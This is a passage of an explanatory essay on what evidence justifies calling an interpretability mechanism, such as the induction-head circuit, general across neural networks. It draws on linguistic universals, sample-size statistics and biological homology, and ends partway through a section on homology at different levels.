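# Standards of Evidence for Claiming That a Model Mechanism Is General

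## What it means to call a model mechanism general

Mechanistic interpretability researchers examine the numbers inside neural networks to learn how the networks compute their outputs. They usually study one network, or a handful, and describe a mechanism, meaning the parts and interactions that produce a given behaviour. They often then say, or let the reader assume, that other networks have the same mechanism. A mechanism is general if it does recur in other networks. Standards of evidence for generality specify what someone has to show, and in how many networks, before the claim is credible. Comparative biology, neuroscience and linguistics have worked on the same problem for much longer, with animals, nervous systems and languages instead of networks.

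### Networks, heads and circuits

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple steps arranged in layers. Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that could come next.

Training starts from random weights, measures the network's error on some data, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many times. Each update is $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the error and $\eta$ for the size of the step. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) characterises such a system by its architecture (the layout of the layers), its dataset, an objective that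 scores performance, and a learning rule with its starting weights. Researchers can inspect all of these, but the computation that training produces is harder to see, because nobody designs it and researchers have to look for it afterwards.

A random seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, most importantly the starting weights. Two runs with the same architecture and data but different seeds produce different weights, even when the networks perform about equally well. Changing the seed is therefore the smallest possible step away from a network already examined.

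Most current language models are transformers. In a transformer, every token position carries a vector, a long list of numbers that each layer adds to. An attention head moves information from one position to another. At each position, the head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector at every position up to that point. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share of attention its position gets. The share that position $t$ gives to position $t'$ is the softmax of $q_t \cdot k_{t'} / \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each query or key vector and the softmax makes the shares add up to one. The head then copies information from the positions it attends to.

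A feature is a pattern in these vectors, often a single direction, that corresponds to some concept. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require that a feature's activity predict the presence of the concept and that changing the feature change the model's behaviour accordingly. A circuit is the set of connected components that carries out one task. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains only 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour, even in the network where researchers found it.

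### A worked example: the induction head

If "Mrs Dursley" appears early in a text and "Mrs" appears again later, "Dursley" is a good guess for the next word. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) identifies the components that make this guess in small, attention-only transformers with two layers. Two attention heads in different layers work together to make it. For example, after the sequence A B C A B, the model should predict C.

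In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward, so each position then carries information about both its own token and the previous one.

| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing of use |
| 2 | B | A came before |
| 3 | C | B came before |
| 4 | A | C came before |
| 5 | B | A came before |

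In the second layer, the induction head works at position 5, where the model predicts the next token. Its query comes from the current token, B. Its keys come from what the previous-token head added, so the query matches position 3, which records that the preceding token was B. The head attends to position 3, copies the token there, and raises the probability of C. More generally, whenever the token at position $j$ also appears at an earlier position $i$, an induction head attends from $j$ to $i+1$ and raises the probability that the token at $i+1$ comes next.

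The order of the layers matters because a head in the first layer can compare only the plain tokens. From position 5, it could find the earlier B but not the position after it. So Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. When they ran the heads on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, the heads still attended to the right places, which rules out the explanation that the model had only memorised which words tend to follow which.

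Elhage and colleagues note in passing, however, that some transformers can build an induction head in a second way, because they store position numbers in the same vectors as the tokens. The model finds the earlier B, reads off its position, and steps one place forward. Observing only where the head attends and what it copies does not distinguish the two methods.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, later defined an induction head by what it does on a repeated random sequence, because many of the 34 transformers they studied were too complicated for an analysis of the weights. The head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise the probability of the token it attends to (copying). A head that passes this test in a new model has the right function, but the test doesn't show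 whether it relies on a previous-token head.

Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that induction heads account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads further into a text, in transformers of any size. For small attention-only models they had strong causal evidence, since removing the heads sharply reduced in-context learning. For large models they rated the evidence for this hypothesis as medium and correlational. One of their six arguments is that many measurements change smoothly from small models to large ones, so the simplest explanation is that the mechanism stays the same. That inference is reasonable, and they called the whole case circumstantial, but it extends a finding about some models to all of them.

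### The universality hypothesis

The expectation that mechanisms will usually generalize is called the universality hypothesis. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed it as one of three claims about neural networks: features are their basic units, weights connect features into circuits, and "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". The paper labelled all three claims speculative and noted that Theodor Schwann had made three claims about cells in 1839, two of which survived and one of which turned out to be badly wrong.

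Olah and colleagues drew their evidence from networks that classify images. They found units that respond to curves, and others that respond to boundaries between fine and coarse texture, in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They called this evidence anecdotal and said that stronger evidence would require researchers to characterise several features closely and show that exactly those features recur across models. Similar activity would not be enough, because different detectors, such as one for fur and one for dogs' bodies, would be active on many of the same pictures. For circuits, researchers would also have to find the matching features in several layers of several models and show the same pattern of weights between them.

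"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" argues that if the universality hypothesis held in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and recognise its entries in model after model. If it was mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a handful of models that matter to society "and hope they stop changing every year". In intermediate cases, some lessons would carry over between models and others would have to be learned afresh. The paper compares the failure of universality to a biology in which every species had its own unrelated set of organelles, but suggests that research on circuits could survive it.

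Later writers have sometimes relied on the hypothesis more heavily. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) presents it as a fundamental premise of the field, without which attempts to understand large language models would be practically doomed. That may be true, but the difficulty of understanding models without universality is not evidence that universality holds.

Barez and colleagues separate two versions of universality. Weak universality is the claim that models converge on the same algorithms or recurring patterns of computation, possibly with different internal encodings. Two models that both use a previous-token head to look up "the token after the last B" would count in its favour even if their vectors had nothing in common. Strong universality is the claim that the internal representations also converge on a shared form. They judge that recurring attention patterns,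 features and circuits support the weak version. The strong version has less support, mostly from numerical scores of similarity between representations, which recent studies have found to be fragile. If only the weak version holds, even a complete understanding of one model may not carry over to the next.

### One model or a population of models

The same experiment can be used to support the claim that GPT-2 does a task with a particular circuit and the broader claim that language models do. The first claim is about a single model instance, which Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines by its particular architecture, starting weights and training dataset. The broader claim is about a population of models, most of which no one has examined, so researchers have to say which population they mean and why the instances they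 examined are representative of it. Trott argues that interpretability research mostly aims at claims about populations but has no settled idea of what a representative sample of models would be.

Trott also ran a small study of how well a finding carries over between very similar models. It examined previous-token heads in Pythia, a family of open language models, using nine seeds at each of four sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. For every head at 16 points in training, Trott measured the average share of attention that went to the immediately preceding token. Strong previous-token attention consistently appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, and a single curve fitted to all the models accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the peak level of this attention. Larger models developed it earlier and reached higher values. The location of the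 heads varied much more, across seeds and especially across sizes. So even among very similar models, "the same head" recurs in some respects and differs in others. The result is limited because all these models had the same training data and Trott measured only where heads attend, which is necessary for their function but does not establish it.

Induction heads show the same unevenness in larger models. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports an intervention (a deliberate change to a component to see what it causes) in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, three models from different families with about a billion active weights each. In each model, removing a group of three or four induction heads damaged the ability to continue repeated synthetic sequences. Removing random heads from the same layers did no such damage in Pythia and OLMo. In OLMoE, removing the induction heads had only 1.4 times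 the effect of removing random ones, apparently because those layers contain many similar heads. Removing a whole group was a sensible precaution because many induction heads work in parallel, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* describes weaker ones making up for the loss of the strongest with almost no drop in accuracy.

That seems to support the claim that models of this class contain a small set of heads on which induction depends. The evidence is weaker for claims about particular heads. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed models from the same three families through training and found that induction appeared early in all of them, after about 6 billion tokens in Pythia and 10 billion in OLMo, and by the first published checkpoint, at 20 billion, in OLMoE. The heads responsible then changed as training continued, and some dominant heads lost the pattern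 altogether. A list of induction heads may therefore fail to generalise even to a later stage of the same network.

The circuit that performs a function can vary as well. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes a July 2026 experiment with a tiny transformer of three layers and one head per layer. Only an induction circuit could solve the task, but the network had room for three different ones. Over several thousand seeds, the starting weights determined which of them the network learned. A researcher who examined one trained network and claimed that the architecture solves the task with that network's circuit would therefore have been wrong about many of the others.

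### Three sciences that compare

Biologists who compare the body parts, genes and development of different species distinguish two reasons why parts may be alike. Homology means that two species have the same part because both inherited it from a common ancestor, as with the bones of a human arm and a bat's wing. Analogy means that parts have similar functions, whether or not they share an origin, as with the wings of birds and insects. Convergence occurs when separate lineages, or separately trained networks, independently arrive at a similar trait. Biologists learned not to infer common descent from resemblance alone, so they developed criteria for homology.

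Interpretability researchers have borrowed the idea of convergent evolution from biology. Olah's rough note *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021) compares universality to echolocation, which dolphins and bats evolved separately, but then qualifies the comparison. Echolocation is a capability, and it isn't very surprising when two networks develop the same capability. Claims of similarity are stronger when they concern more internal properties. Universal features would be more like two lineages evolving the same chemical, and universal circuits more like the same mutation arising several times.

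Neuroscientists compare nerve cells and circuits between individual animals and between species. Nervous systems can produce much the same activity from quite different combinations of cell properties and connection strengths, which is known as degeneracy. A match in output is therefore only a starting point for comparison and does not show that the wiring is the same. Trott notes that degeneracy is well attested in biological networks, and that neurophysiologists still generalise by comparing several features of cells, including the genes they express, the timing of their activity and their anatomical connections.

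Linguists compare sounds, word order and grammar across the world's languages to find patterns that hold for all or most of them. In the past, they mistook features of a few familiar languages for laws of language. European languages resemble one another partly because many descend from a common source and their speakers have been in contact for centuries, so agreement among ten of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent languages. Linguists now account for relatedness and contact when choosing which languages to sample. Trott points out a similar problem in cognitive science, where studies have long relied too heavily on English speakers from Western, industrialised countries. Interpretability research has also focused on a narrow range of cases. The methods that Barez and colleagues survey were developed mostly on transformer language models that produce text one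 token at a time, and how much of what these methods reveal holds for other architectures is still an open question.

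## Stating the claim and counting the evidence it needs

The claim "language models have induction heads" is too vague to test. A one-layer model without an induction head would refute the claim if it covers all language models, but would be irrelevant if it covers only those with more than one layer. Before counting evidence, a researcher has to state the population (which models the claim covers), the form (whether it applies to all of them, most of them, or only those that meet some condition) and the level of description (how much of the mechanism has to recur).

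### Population and level of description

Linguists who propose a universal usually mean it to hold for any human language. In *A general method for the statistical evaluation of typological distributions*, Bickel takes the population to be every language that people have ever produced or ever will. Linguists cannot draw a random sample from this population because they have access only to the few languages that happen to be documented today. Bickel calls this the inference problem. According to Evans and Levinson's 2009 paper *The myth of language universals*, people speak about 7,000 languages now and have probably spoken at least half a million, and fewer than one in ten of the living ones has a decent description.

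Interpretability researchers can avoid the inference problem by choosing a narrow enough population, such as all the networks that a single training recipe would produce from different random seeds. Each new seed is a random draw from that population, and anyone with enough computing power can make more draws. Some populations are small enough to examine completely, like the nine Pythia seeds at each size that Trott studied. The population of all transformer language models is much harder to sample, because it includes models that companies keep private and models that nobody has trained yet. A result from many seeds supports a claim about the recipe. Extending it to transformers in general is a separate step that researchers should state explicitly.

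A claim can be true at one level of description and false at the next. On the loosest reading, two models share induction if both can continue a repeated random sequence. A stricter reading requires a head that attends to the right token and copies it, and a still stricter one requires that head to rely on a previous-token head. In the July 2026 experiment, all the tiny transformers that solved the task had an induction circuit, but they did not all have the same one.

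A claim stated loosely enough becomes true by definition. Greenberg, who founded the modern study of linguistic universals, set aside any feature that something must have for people to call it a language. Bickel adds that some universals follow from the framework linguists use to describe languages. If a framework always puts the object to the left of the verb, then every language has an "underlying" object-verb order, and no fieldwork could show otherwise. Similarly, every attention head in a standard transformer has queries and keys because engineers built it that way. A researcher who describes a mechanism only in those terms will find it in every transformer but learn nothing about training.

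### The forms of a universal

In 1963 Joseph Greenberg proposed 45 universals of grammar on the basis of 30 languages. One of the best known, Universal 4, is that languages with normal SOV order (subject, then object, then verb) are postpositional "with overwhelmingly greater than chance frequency". Postpositional languages put words like "on" after the noun ("the table on"). Universal 4 is implicational, because it links one property to another, and statistical, because it allows exceptions.

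A universal can be absolute or statistical, and either kind can be unconditional or conditional (implicational). Evans and Levinson, following Greenberg, set out the four resulting forms. The table pairs each form with a claim about induction heads, where "the circuit" means an induction head that relies on a previous-token head.

| Form | Example from linguistics | Claim about induction heads |
|---|---|---|
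| Absolute, unconditional | In all languages, the "if" clause normally comes before the conclusion (universal 14) | Every transformer language model has the circuit |
| Statistical, unconditional | Most languages put the subject first | Most transformer language models have the circuit |
| Absolute, implicational | Languages with verb-subject-object order always have prepositions (universal 3) | Every transformer language model with at least two attention layers has the circuit |
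| Statistical, implicational | Languages with SOV order tend to have postpositions (universal 4) | Transformer language models with at least two attention layers tend to have the circuit |

The absolute, unconditional claim about induction heads is already false, because Elhage and colleagues found no induction heads in one-layer models. The absolute implicational claim excludes one-layer models, but a single deeper model without the circuit would refute it. Such a model would not necessarily refute the two statistical claims, but to test them, a researcher has to say what share counts as "most", or what comparison "tend to" implies.

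Unconditional statistical claims also have a weakness, because their percentages depend on what happens to be in the population. Languages with subject-verb-object order are common partly because Bantu and Austronesian languages spread over large areas for reasons unrelated to grammar. Dryer (1998) estimates in *Why Statistical Universals are Better than Absolute Universals* that without those expansions there might be only half as many such languages. Similarly, the share of transformers with induction heads would fall if hobbyists trained a million one-layer models. Implicational claims are less affected by such accidents because they compare models that have some property with models that lack it.

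A high rate of co-occurrence supports a link between two features only if it exceeds the base rate. *A Bayesian Model for Discovering Typological Implications* (2009) considers a report that 16 out of 19 languages whose verb precedes the object have prepositions. If 99 per cent of all languages had prepositions, that rate of 84 per cent would be surprisingly low. The same problem would affect a report that 19 out of 19 models with induction heads also have previous-token heads. Previous-token heads appeared consistently in the Pythia models, so they may be present in nearly every transformer, whether or not it has induction heads. To show a link between the two, a researcher also needs models without induction heads, such as one-layer models or checkpoints from early in training.

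Many linguists once took it for granted that languages that put the object before the verb also tend to put the adjective before the noun. According to Ladd, Roberts and Dediu (2015), in *Correlational Studies in Typological and Historical Linguistics*, this idea entered mainstream grammatical theory in the early 1980s as part of a general principle about word order. It failed this kind of check when Dryer counted genera, which are groups of languages about as closely related as the subfamilies of Indo-European. Among genera with object-verb order, 62 contained languages with the adjective first and 96 contained languages with the noun first. The adjective came first more often in only one of six large regions of the world, Eurasia, where the count was 28 to 6. Someone who knew mainly Eurasian languages would have had good reason to believe in the tendency. Interpretability researchers who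 know mainly GPT-2 and Pythia could likewise mistake a pattern in those models for a general one.

### The dispute over absolute universals

Evans and Levinson argue that almost no interesting property belongs to every language. They give counterexamples to a published list of supposedly uncontroversial universals. Chinese and Malay do not mark tense, for instance, and many languages have no auxiliary verbs. The universals that survive tend to be trivial. All spoken languages have phonetic vowels, but listeners could scarcely hear speech without them, and sign languages have none. Greenberg himself had complained of the "meagreness and relative triteness" of statements that hold for all languages.

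Absolute universals also tend to turn into statistical ones as linguists examine more languages. Greenberg supposed that every language expresses negation by adding something to the sentence, but Classical Tamil does it by leaving out the tense marking that the positive sentence would have. Adding a condition to a universal makes it somewhat less likely to be overturned, but mainly because the claim then applies to fewer languages, so linguists have to examine more languages to find an exception.

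The main replies came from generative linguists, who follow Noam Chomsky in looking for universals in the mental rules behind speech. *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses* (Verkerk, Shcherbakova and colleagues, 2025) reports that one common reply was that Evans and Levinson had looked only at surface features of languages, whereas generative universals are at a deeper level. Iris Berent, in a commentary published with Evans and Levinson's article, gives an example involving syllables. On one theory, every speaker's grammar includes a preference for syllables that begin with a consonant, but other preferences can override it. A language with many syllables that begin with vowels would therefore not be a counterexample, because its speakers could still have the preference.

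Claiming that a structure is hidden could easily become an excuse for missing evidence, but Berent describes experiments that could prove such claims wrong. Across languages, a syllable is more likely to start with "bl" than with "lb", and the theory attributes this to a preference that all speakers share. English has no syllables like "bnif", "bdif" or "lbif", so English speakers cannot have learned to rank them by hearing them. Yet English speakers prefer them in that order, and often mishear "lbif" as "lebif". Korean speakers, whose language arguably has no such consonant clusters at all, gave similar results. Berent accepts that these results do not establish that the preference is universal or innate. They do show that researchers can test a claim about hidden structure in people whose language shows no sign of it.

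Evans and Levinson have good reason to worry about claims at this depth. In English, "he saw him" cannot mean that he saw himself, and generative linguists proposed a universal principle to explain why. But in many languages, including Old English, the equivalent sentence can have that meaning. A defender of the principle can answer that those languages have two pronouns that sound alike, but this risks assuming the principle in order to save it. Evans and Levinson write that, because the two camps have no shared rules of argument, linguistics has never kept an agreed record of which proposed universals have held up.

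Their case against surface universals is convincing. The generative reply works only where a deeper claim comes with a test it could fail, as Berent's does. Interpretability researchers will face similar arguments. If a model cannot continue repeated sequences, someone may reply that it has the induction circuit but other components suppress it. This could be true, and it is easier to check in a network than in a brain because a researcher can remove the suspected components and see whether the behaviour appears. For the reply to be legitimate, its defenders should say before running the test which result would count against it.

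### The case for statistical universals

Dryer uses data from more than 850 languages to argue that a tendency is a better scientific claim than an absolute universal. Most people would assume the reverse, because a single exception refutes an absolute universal, whereas nobody can say exactly how many exceptions would refute a tendency.

Dryer calls a hypothesis falsifiable if some conceivable evidence would show it to be false, and testable if other conceivable evidence would also show it to be true. An absolute universal about all possible languages is falsifiable but not testable, because however many languages fit it, an exception may have died out unrecorded or may be a language that people could have spoken but never did. Statistical universals are testable. Evidence showed the supposed tendency for object-verb languages to put the adjective before the noun to be false, and Universal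 4, that SOV languages tend to have postpositions, to be true. SOV languages with postpositions appeared in 112 genera and those with prepositions in 7, and postpositions were more common in all six regions. If languages had no preference and the regions were independent, the chance of all six agreeing would be 1 in 32.

The argument also depends on how languages vary. Dryer finds that they cluster around common types and become gradually rarer further out. If they instead filled a region with a sharp edge, as physical phenomena governed by exact laws do, finding none beyond the edge would suggest that none could exist there. With a gradual distribution, an absolute universal only describes the languages found so far. Linguists once knew of no language whose normal word order put the object first, and one of them offered an explanation of why there were none. Shortly afterwards, another linguist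 described Hixkaryana, a language of Brazil that puts the object first.

Nobody yet knows whether mechanisms in neural networks apply consistently up to a clear boundary or gradually apply less often. The uneven results on induction heads in OLMoE look more like a gradual decline, so it would be sensible to expect exceptions until someone gives a reason why there cannot be any.

A statement that holds without exception can be less informative than one that mostly holds. To remove the exceptions, a linguist usually has to weaken the statement until it covers the strangest known language, and it then no longer describes what most languages are like. "Every transformer language model moves information between positions" has no exceptions but gives almost no information. "Most transformer language models with at least two attention layers continue repeated sequences using a previous-token head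 and an induction head" may have many exceptions, but it would be much more useful to an engineer.

Some universals stated as absolute hold up as tendencies. Universal 3 says that languages with verb-subject-object order always have prepositions. Dryer found 5 genera that break it and 20 that conform, so "always" is wrong, but there is probably a real preference. Dryer also found that all 50 languages in the data that order comparisons as "Juan than older", from 33 genera, had postpositions. Dryer still concluded only that there is a tendency, and suspected that exceptions were missing because relatively few languages had data on comparisons.

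Researchers can still write "all" in some cases. Dryer distinguishes a summary of the data so far, a hypothesis proposed to see whether it fails, and a claim about what others will find. "All three models we examined have induction heads" is a summary. "All models of this size have them" can be a useful hypothesis, because the bold wording encourages other people to report exceptions. Dryer thinks an absolute universal is never justified as a claim. Linguists often blur these categories, so a summary later passes for a well-supported claim. Some interpretability researchers have treated the universality hypothesis the same way.

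Small samples are more useful for generating hypotheses than for supporting general claims. When Verkerk and colleagues tested 191 proposed linguistic universals against a much larger database, about a third were supported. Neither the size nor the geographical bias of the original sample predicted which ones would be. Greenberg's 30 languages were therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses, but the failure rate shows why such proposals need a separate test. Interpretability researchers can likewise treat a circuit found in one or two models as a hypothesis to test separately.

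### How many models it takes

Piantadosi and Gibson (2013), in *Quantitative Standards for Absolute Linguistic Universals*, asked whether a survey of languages could ever justify an absolute universal, the claim that a pattern has no exceptions. They worked out a frequentist method, based on how often a survey would lead to a mistaken conclusion, and a Bayesian method, based on how strongly the data favour one hypothesis over another. By either method, a survey could in principle justify such a claim, but it would generally need an unachievable number of independent languages.

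As a simplification, suppose a share $s$ of the models in a population have some mechanism, and a researcher examines $n$ models drawn independently from that population. The probability that all $n$ have the mechanism is $s^n$.

For the frequentist calculation, the researcher looks for the lowest value of $s$ that a perfect record leaves reasonably believable. By the usual convention, this is the value at which a perfect record would occur only 5 per cent of the time, so $s^n = 0.05$. The 95 per cent upper bound on the share of models that lack the mechanism is therefore

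$$1 - 0.05^{1/n},$$

which is roughly $3/n$ once $n$ is larger than about 20.

A Bayes factor compares two hypotheses by dividing the probability of the data under one by their probability under the other. If all models have the mechanism, the probability of finding it in all $n$ models tested is 1. If only a share $s$ have it, the probability is $s^n$. The Bayes factor in favour of "all" is therefore $1/s^n$. A factor of 1 means that the data do not favour either hypothesis, and a factor of 20 is fairly strong evidence.

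| Independent models, no exceptions | Upper bound on share lacking the mechanism | Bayes factor, "all" against "90% have it" | "All" against "99% have it" | "All" against "99.9% have it" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 1.4 | 1.03 | 1.003 |
| 10 | 26% | 2.9 | 1.1 | 1.01 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 24 | 1.35 | 1.03 |
| 300 | 1% | about 50 trillion | 20 | 1.35 |

Interpretability studies often test three models, as *Spectral Probe-Circuits* did when it removed induction heads. Even if all three had given equally clear results and were independent of one another, up to 63 per cent of the models in the population could lack the mechanism. Three successes make it unlikely that the mechanism is very rare, but they cannot show that most models have it.

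If all 30 models tested have a mechanism, that is good evidence that more than 90 per cent of models have it. It is almost no evidence that all models have it rather than 99 per cent, because a population in which 99 per cent have it would produce the same result about three times in four. Someone who began by thinking "all" and "99 per cent" equally likely would end up only 57 per cent confident in "all". A perfect record in 300 models would raise that figure to 95 per cent, but it would hardly distinguish "all" from "99.9 per cent". Doing that equally well takes about 3,000 models, and each further factor of ten in precision takes ten times as many. A finite sample can therefore establish "nearly all", but it cannot rule out every proportion just below 100 per cent.

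Linguists run out of independent cases long before that. Evans and Levinson estimate that the world's languages fall into 300 or 400 groups with no demonstrated relationship, so finding a pattern in every group would only just distinguish "all" from "99 per cent". If each of the 33 genera in Dryer's example about comparisons is an independent case, the upper bound on the rate of exceptions is 8.7 per cent, which fits his decision to call the pattern a tendency. Larger surveys can also miss rare types. Culbertson, Schouwstra and Kirby (2020) point out that linguists have carefully analysed noun-phrase word order in only about 700 languages, so any single order could be missing by chance. Even if all 700 were independent, an order that occurs in 0.4 per cent of languages would have about a 6 per cent chance of not turning up.

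Unlike linguists, interpretability researchers can make new cases. The July 2026 experiment on tiny transformers used several thousand seeds, which is more independent cases than linguistics will ever have. This advantage disappears for large models, which cost too much to train hundreds of times, and for claims about broad populations of models. A thousand seeds of one training recipe are a thousand independent cases for a claim about that recipe, but they may count as little more than one for a claim about language models in general, because related cases provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

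The numbers in the table also assume that the test for the mechanism never passes a model that lacks it. If the test wrongly passes a fraction $f$ of such models, the researcher has to divide the upper bound by $1 - f$. With 30 models and a test that passes half of those it should fail, the bound rises from 9.5 to 19 per cent. This matters for induction heads because the usual test on repeated random sequences works well for the looser description of the mechanism but is unreliable for the stricter one.

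Bayes factors can also mislead because they depend heavily on the choice of rival hypothesis. Verkerk and colleagues quote Piantadosi and Gibson's demand that linguists accompany universals with "some measure of the strength of evidence", such as a Bayes factor against a null hypothesis. Interpretability should adopt this norm, but with care over the rival. Suppose the rival to "all" is that the share could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, with every value equally likely. The probability of a perfect record is then the average of $s^n$, which is $1/(n+1)$, so 30 models give a Bayes factor of 31 in favour of "all". The same 30 models gave only 1.35 against "99 per cent". The larger number mostly reflects how badly the data fit shares such as 20 or 50 per cent, which few people would still defend after 30 successes. A researcher who reports a Bayes factor for "all" should therefore include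 the comparison with "99 per cent".

An exception also does much less damage to a statistical claim than to a universal one. If one model in 30 turns out to lack the mechanism, the claim that all models have it is false, but the upper bound on the share that lack it rises only from 9.5 to about 15 per cent. The researcher's next step depends on why that model is different, but the main finding is still usable. For most purposes, then, the best claim to publish is a statistical one with a named population, the number of independent models and the bound.

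### When theory can support "all"

Three hundred conforming cases without an exception favour "all" over "99 per cent", so Dryer's claim that no amount of conforming data gives any reason to believe a universal has no exceptions is slightly too strong. But the data can raise the probability of "all" only if that probability was already above zero. Someone who spreads their belief smoothly over every possible share of conforming cases gives exactly 100 per cent a probability of zero, and no number of successes will change that. Taking "all" seriously therefore requires a reason from outside the sample to think that exceptions are impossible.

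Chomsky offered linguists a reason of this kind. Humans are not born to learn one language rather than another, so if a child could not learn English without already having some principle, then every child has that principle. On this argument, a single language is enough to establish a universal. The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it is difficult to establish that children could not learn the principle from what they hear. Evans and Levinson discuss a proposed principle that rules out questions such as "Where did John say whether we had to get off the bus?" Nobody tells English-speaking children that this sentence is wrong, which seemed to show that the principle was innate. But it works differently in Italian and Russian, so children must learn at least some of the details. Bickel (2014) adds in *On Edge*, a message to a linguists' mailing list, that such arguments have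 become harder to sustain since researchers showed that learners can acquire more complex grammars from data than people had assumed.

The premises are much easier to check in a neural network, because its designers know the architecture exactly. For example, any attention-only transformer in which an induction head relies on a previous-token head has at least two attention layers. This claim needs no survey of models, because keys in the first layer carry no information about the preceding token.

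The converse claim is that any transformer with at least two attention layers has such a head. The architecture makes the circuit possible, but whether it appears depends on the training data and on the solution training reaches. A model that never saw repeated text would gain little from it. Theory could support this claim only if someone proved that training on certain data always leads to the circuit, or that no other circuit could produce the behaviour. The July 2026 task meets the second condition by design, but nobody has shown either for ordinary language models, so the evidence has to come from counting how many models have the head.

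Even the claim that follows from the architecture holds only for models that meet its premises. For example, in a transformer that mixed each token's key with the previous token's key, a single attention layer would have the information it needs.

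## Deciding when two mechanisms are the same

Finding a mechanism in all 30 of 30 models supports a claim of generality only if the researcher can tell whether it is the same mechanism in each. Separately trained networks never have the same weights, so a useful standard must ignore some differences and treat others as decisive. Biologists have worked on this question about body parts for two centuries, and linguists have faced it when comparing grammars.

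### From Owen's definition to common descent

In 1843 the British anatomist Richard Owen named two kinds of likeness. Homologues are the "same organ in different animals", whatever its shape or function. Analogues are parts of different animals that have the same function. A whale's flipper and a bat's wing are homologues, although one is used for swimming and the other for flying. Two parts can be both, like the front legs of a horse and a dog.

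Owen's definition leaves open how to recognise the same organ. Anatomists already had two tests, whose origins Brigandt describes in *Homology*. The French anatomist Étienne Geoffroy Saint-Hilaire relied on connections. However much a bone changes shape between species, it usually adjoins the same other bones, and the same nerves run to the same muscles. Geoffroy used such connections to identify the wishbone in fishes, although anatomists had thought it unique to birds. The embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer relied on development, and held that two adult organs are the same if they grow from the same structure in the embryo. He denied that an insect's tracheae and a vertebrate's windpipe were the same organ because, although both carry air, they develop differently.

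Charles Darwin's theory of evolution then explained why these correspondences exist, and by 1870 biologists were defining homologues as parts inherited from a common ancestor. Fitch (2000) calls two characters homologous if they descend from one ancestral character, and analogous if they are similar but descend from unrelated ones. Owen had defined analogy by function alone.

The new definition changed little about how biologists worked. According to Brigandt, they still identified homologues by position and development, and drew family trees from the results. Sometimes the two tests disagreed. Comparisons of adult fish suggested that paired fins had evolved from gill arches, whereas comparisons of embryos pointed to folds along the body. Biologists could not settle the dispute with these methods, and many younger researchers abandoned such questions for experiments. In the second half of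 the twentieth century, biologists reversed the procedure. They now work out a tree from many characters together, then ask whether inheritance best explains a particular likeness.

Defining homology by descent also separates it from similarity, which comes in degrees. Molecular biologists often call two genes "60 per cent homologous" when 60 per cent of their sequences match. A letter to *Cell*, *"Homology" in Proteins and Nucleic Acids* (1987), objected that two sequences either have a common origin or do not, and that the loose usage was muddling people's thinking. Brigandt (2003), in *Homology in Comparative, Molecular, and Evolutionary Developmental Biology*, is more forgiving, because similarity may be all a molecular biologist needs to predict what a new protein does. Interpretability researchers should still keep the two apart. If the circuits found in two models have an overlap score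 of 0.6, concluding that the models have the same circuit still requires an argument.

### Working tests for homology

In 1952 the German zoologist Adolf Remane set out three criteria for homology that biologists still use.

Geoffroy's test, the criterion of position, matches parts by what they connect to. The single bone in a bat's upper arm meets the shoulder at one end and a pair of forearm bones at the other, as in a human, so the two are the same bone even though the bat's is much thinner.

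Special quality means detailed resemblance in features that the part's function does not require. A narwhal's tusk looks like a horn growing from the animal's head, but we can identify it as a tooth because it consists of dentine around a pulp cavity, as other mammals' teeth do.

The third criterion, intermediate forms, can link parts that fail the other two. Two of the bones in a mammal's middle ear look nothing like the bones of a reptile's jaw joint and do a different job, but fossils connect them. *On the earliest evolution of the mammaliaform teeth* describes *Morganucodon*, a mammal relative that lived about 200 million years ago and had two jaw joints side by side. A new joint carried most of the chewing load, while the bones of the old one had shrunk and were taking on a role in hearing. Human embryos pass through a stage with the same double joint.

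In 1982, the British palaeontologist Colin Patterson proposed a different set of three tests for use with family trees. A proposed homology has to pass all of them.

| Patterson's test | What it requires | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | The parts resemble each other in structure, position or development | The wings of bats and birds are both forelimbs with a flight surface |
| Conjunction | No single animal has both parts | If angels existed, with arms as well as wings, their wings could not be the homologues of our arms |
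| Congruence | The proposed homology fits the family tree that other characters support | Fur, milk and ear bones group bats with mice and horses, so a winged ancestor shared with birds is very unlikely |

A resemblance can fail the conjunction test without being accidental. The vertebrae in a backbone resemble one another because the body builds the same kind of part repeatedly. Biologists call this serial homology, and it makes it harder to say which snake vertebra corresponds to a particular human one than to say whether snakes have vertebrae.

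### The same part at one level but not at another

Bat and bird wings pass Patterson's tests of homology as forelimbs but not as wings. The last common ancestor of bats and birds had forelimbs with the familiar arrangement of bones, which both groups inherited, but it could not fly, so the two groups evolved wings separately. We therefore can't say whether the wings are homologous without specifying whether we are comparing them as forelimbs or as wings.

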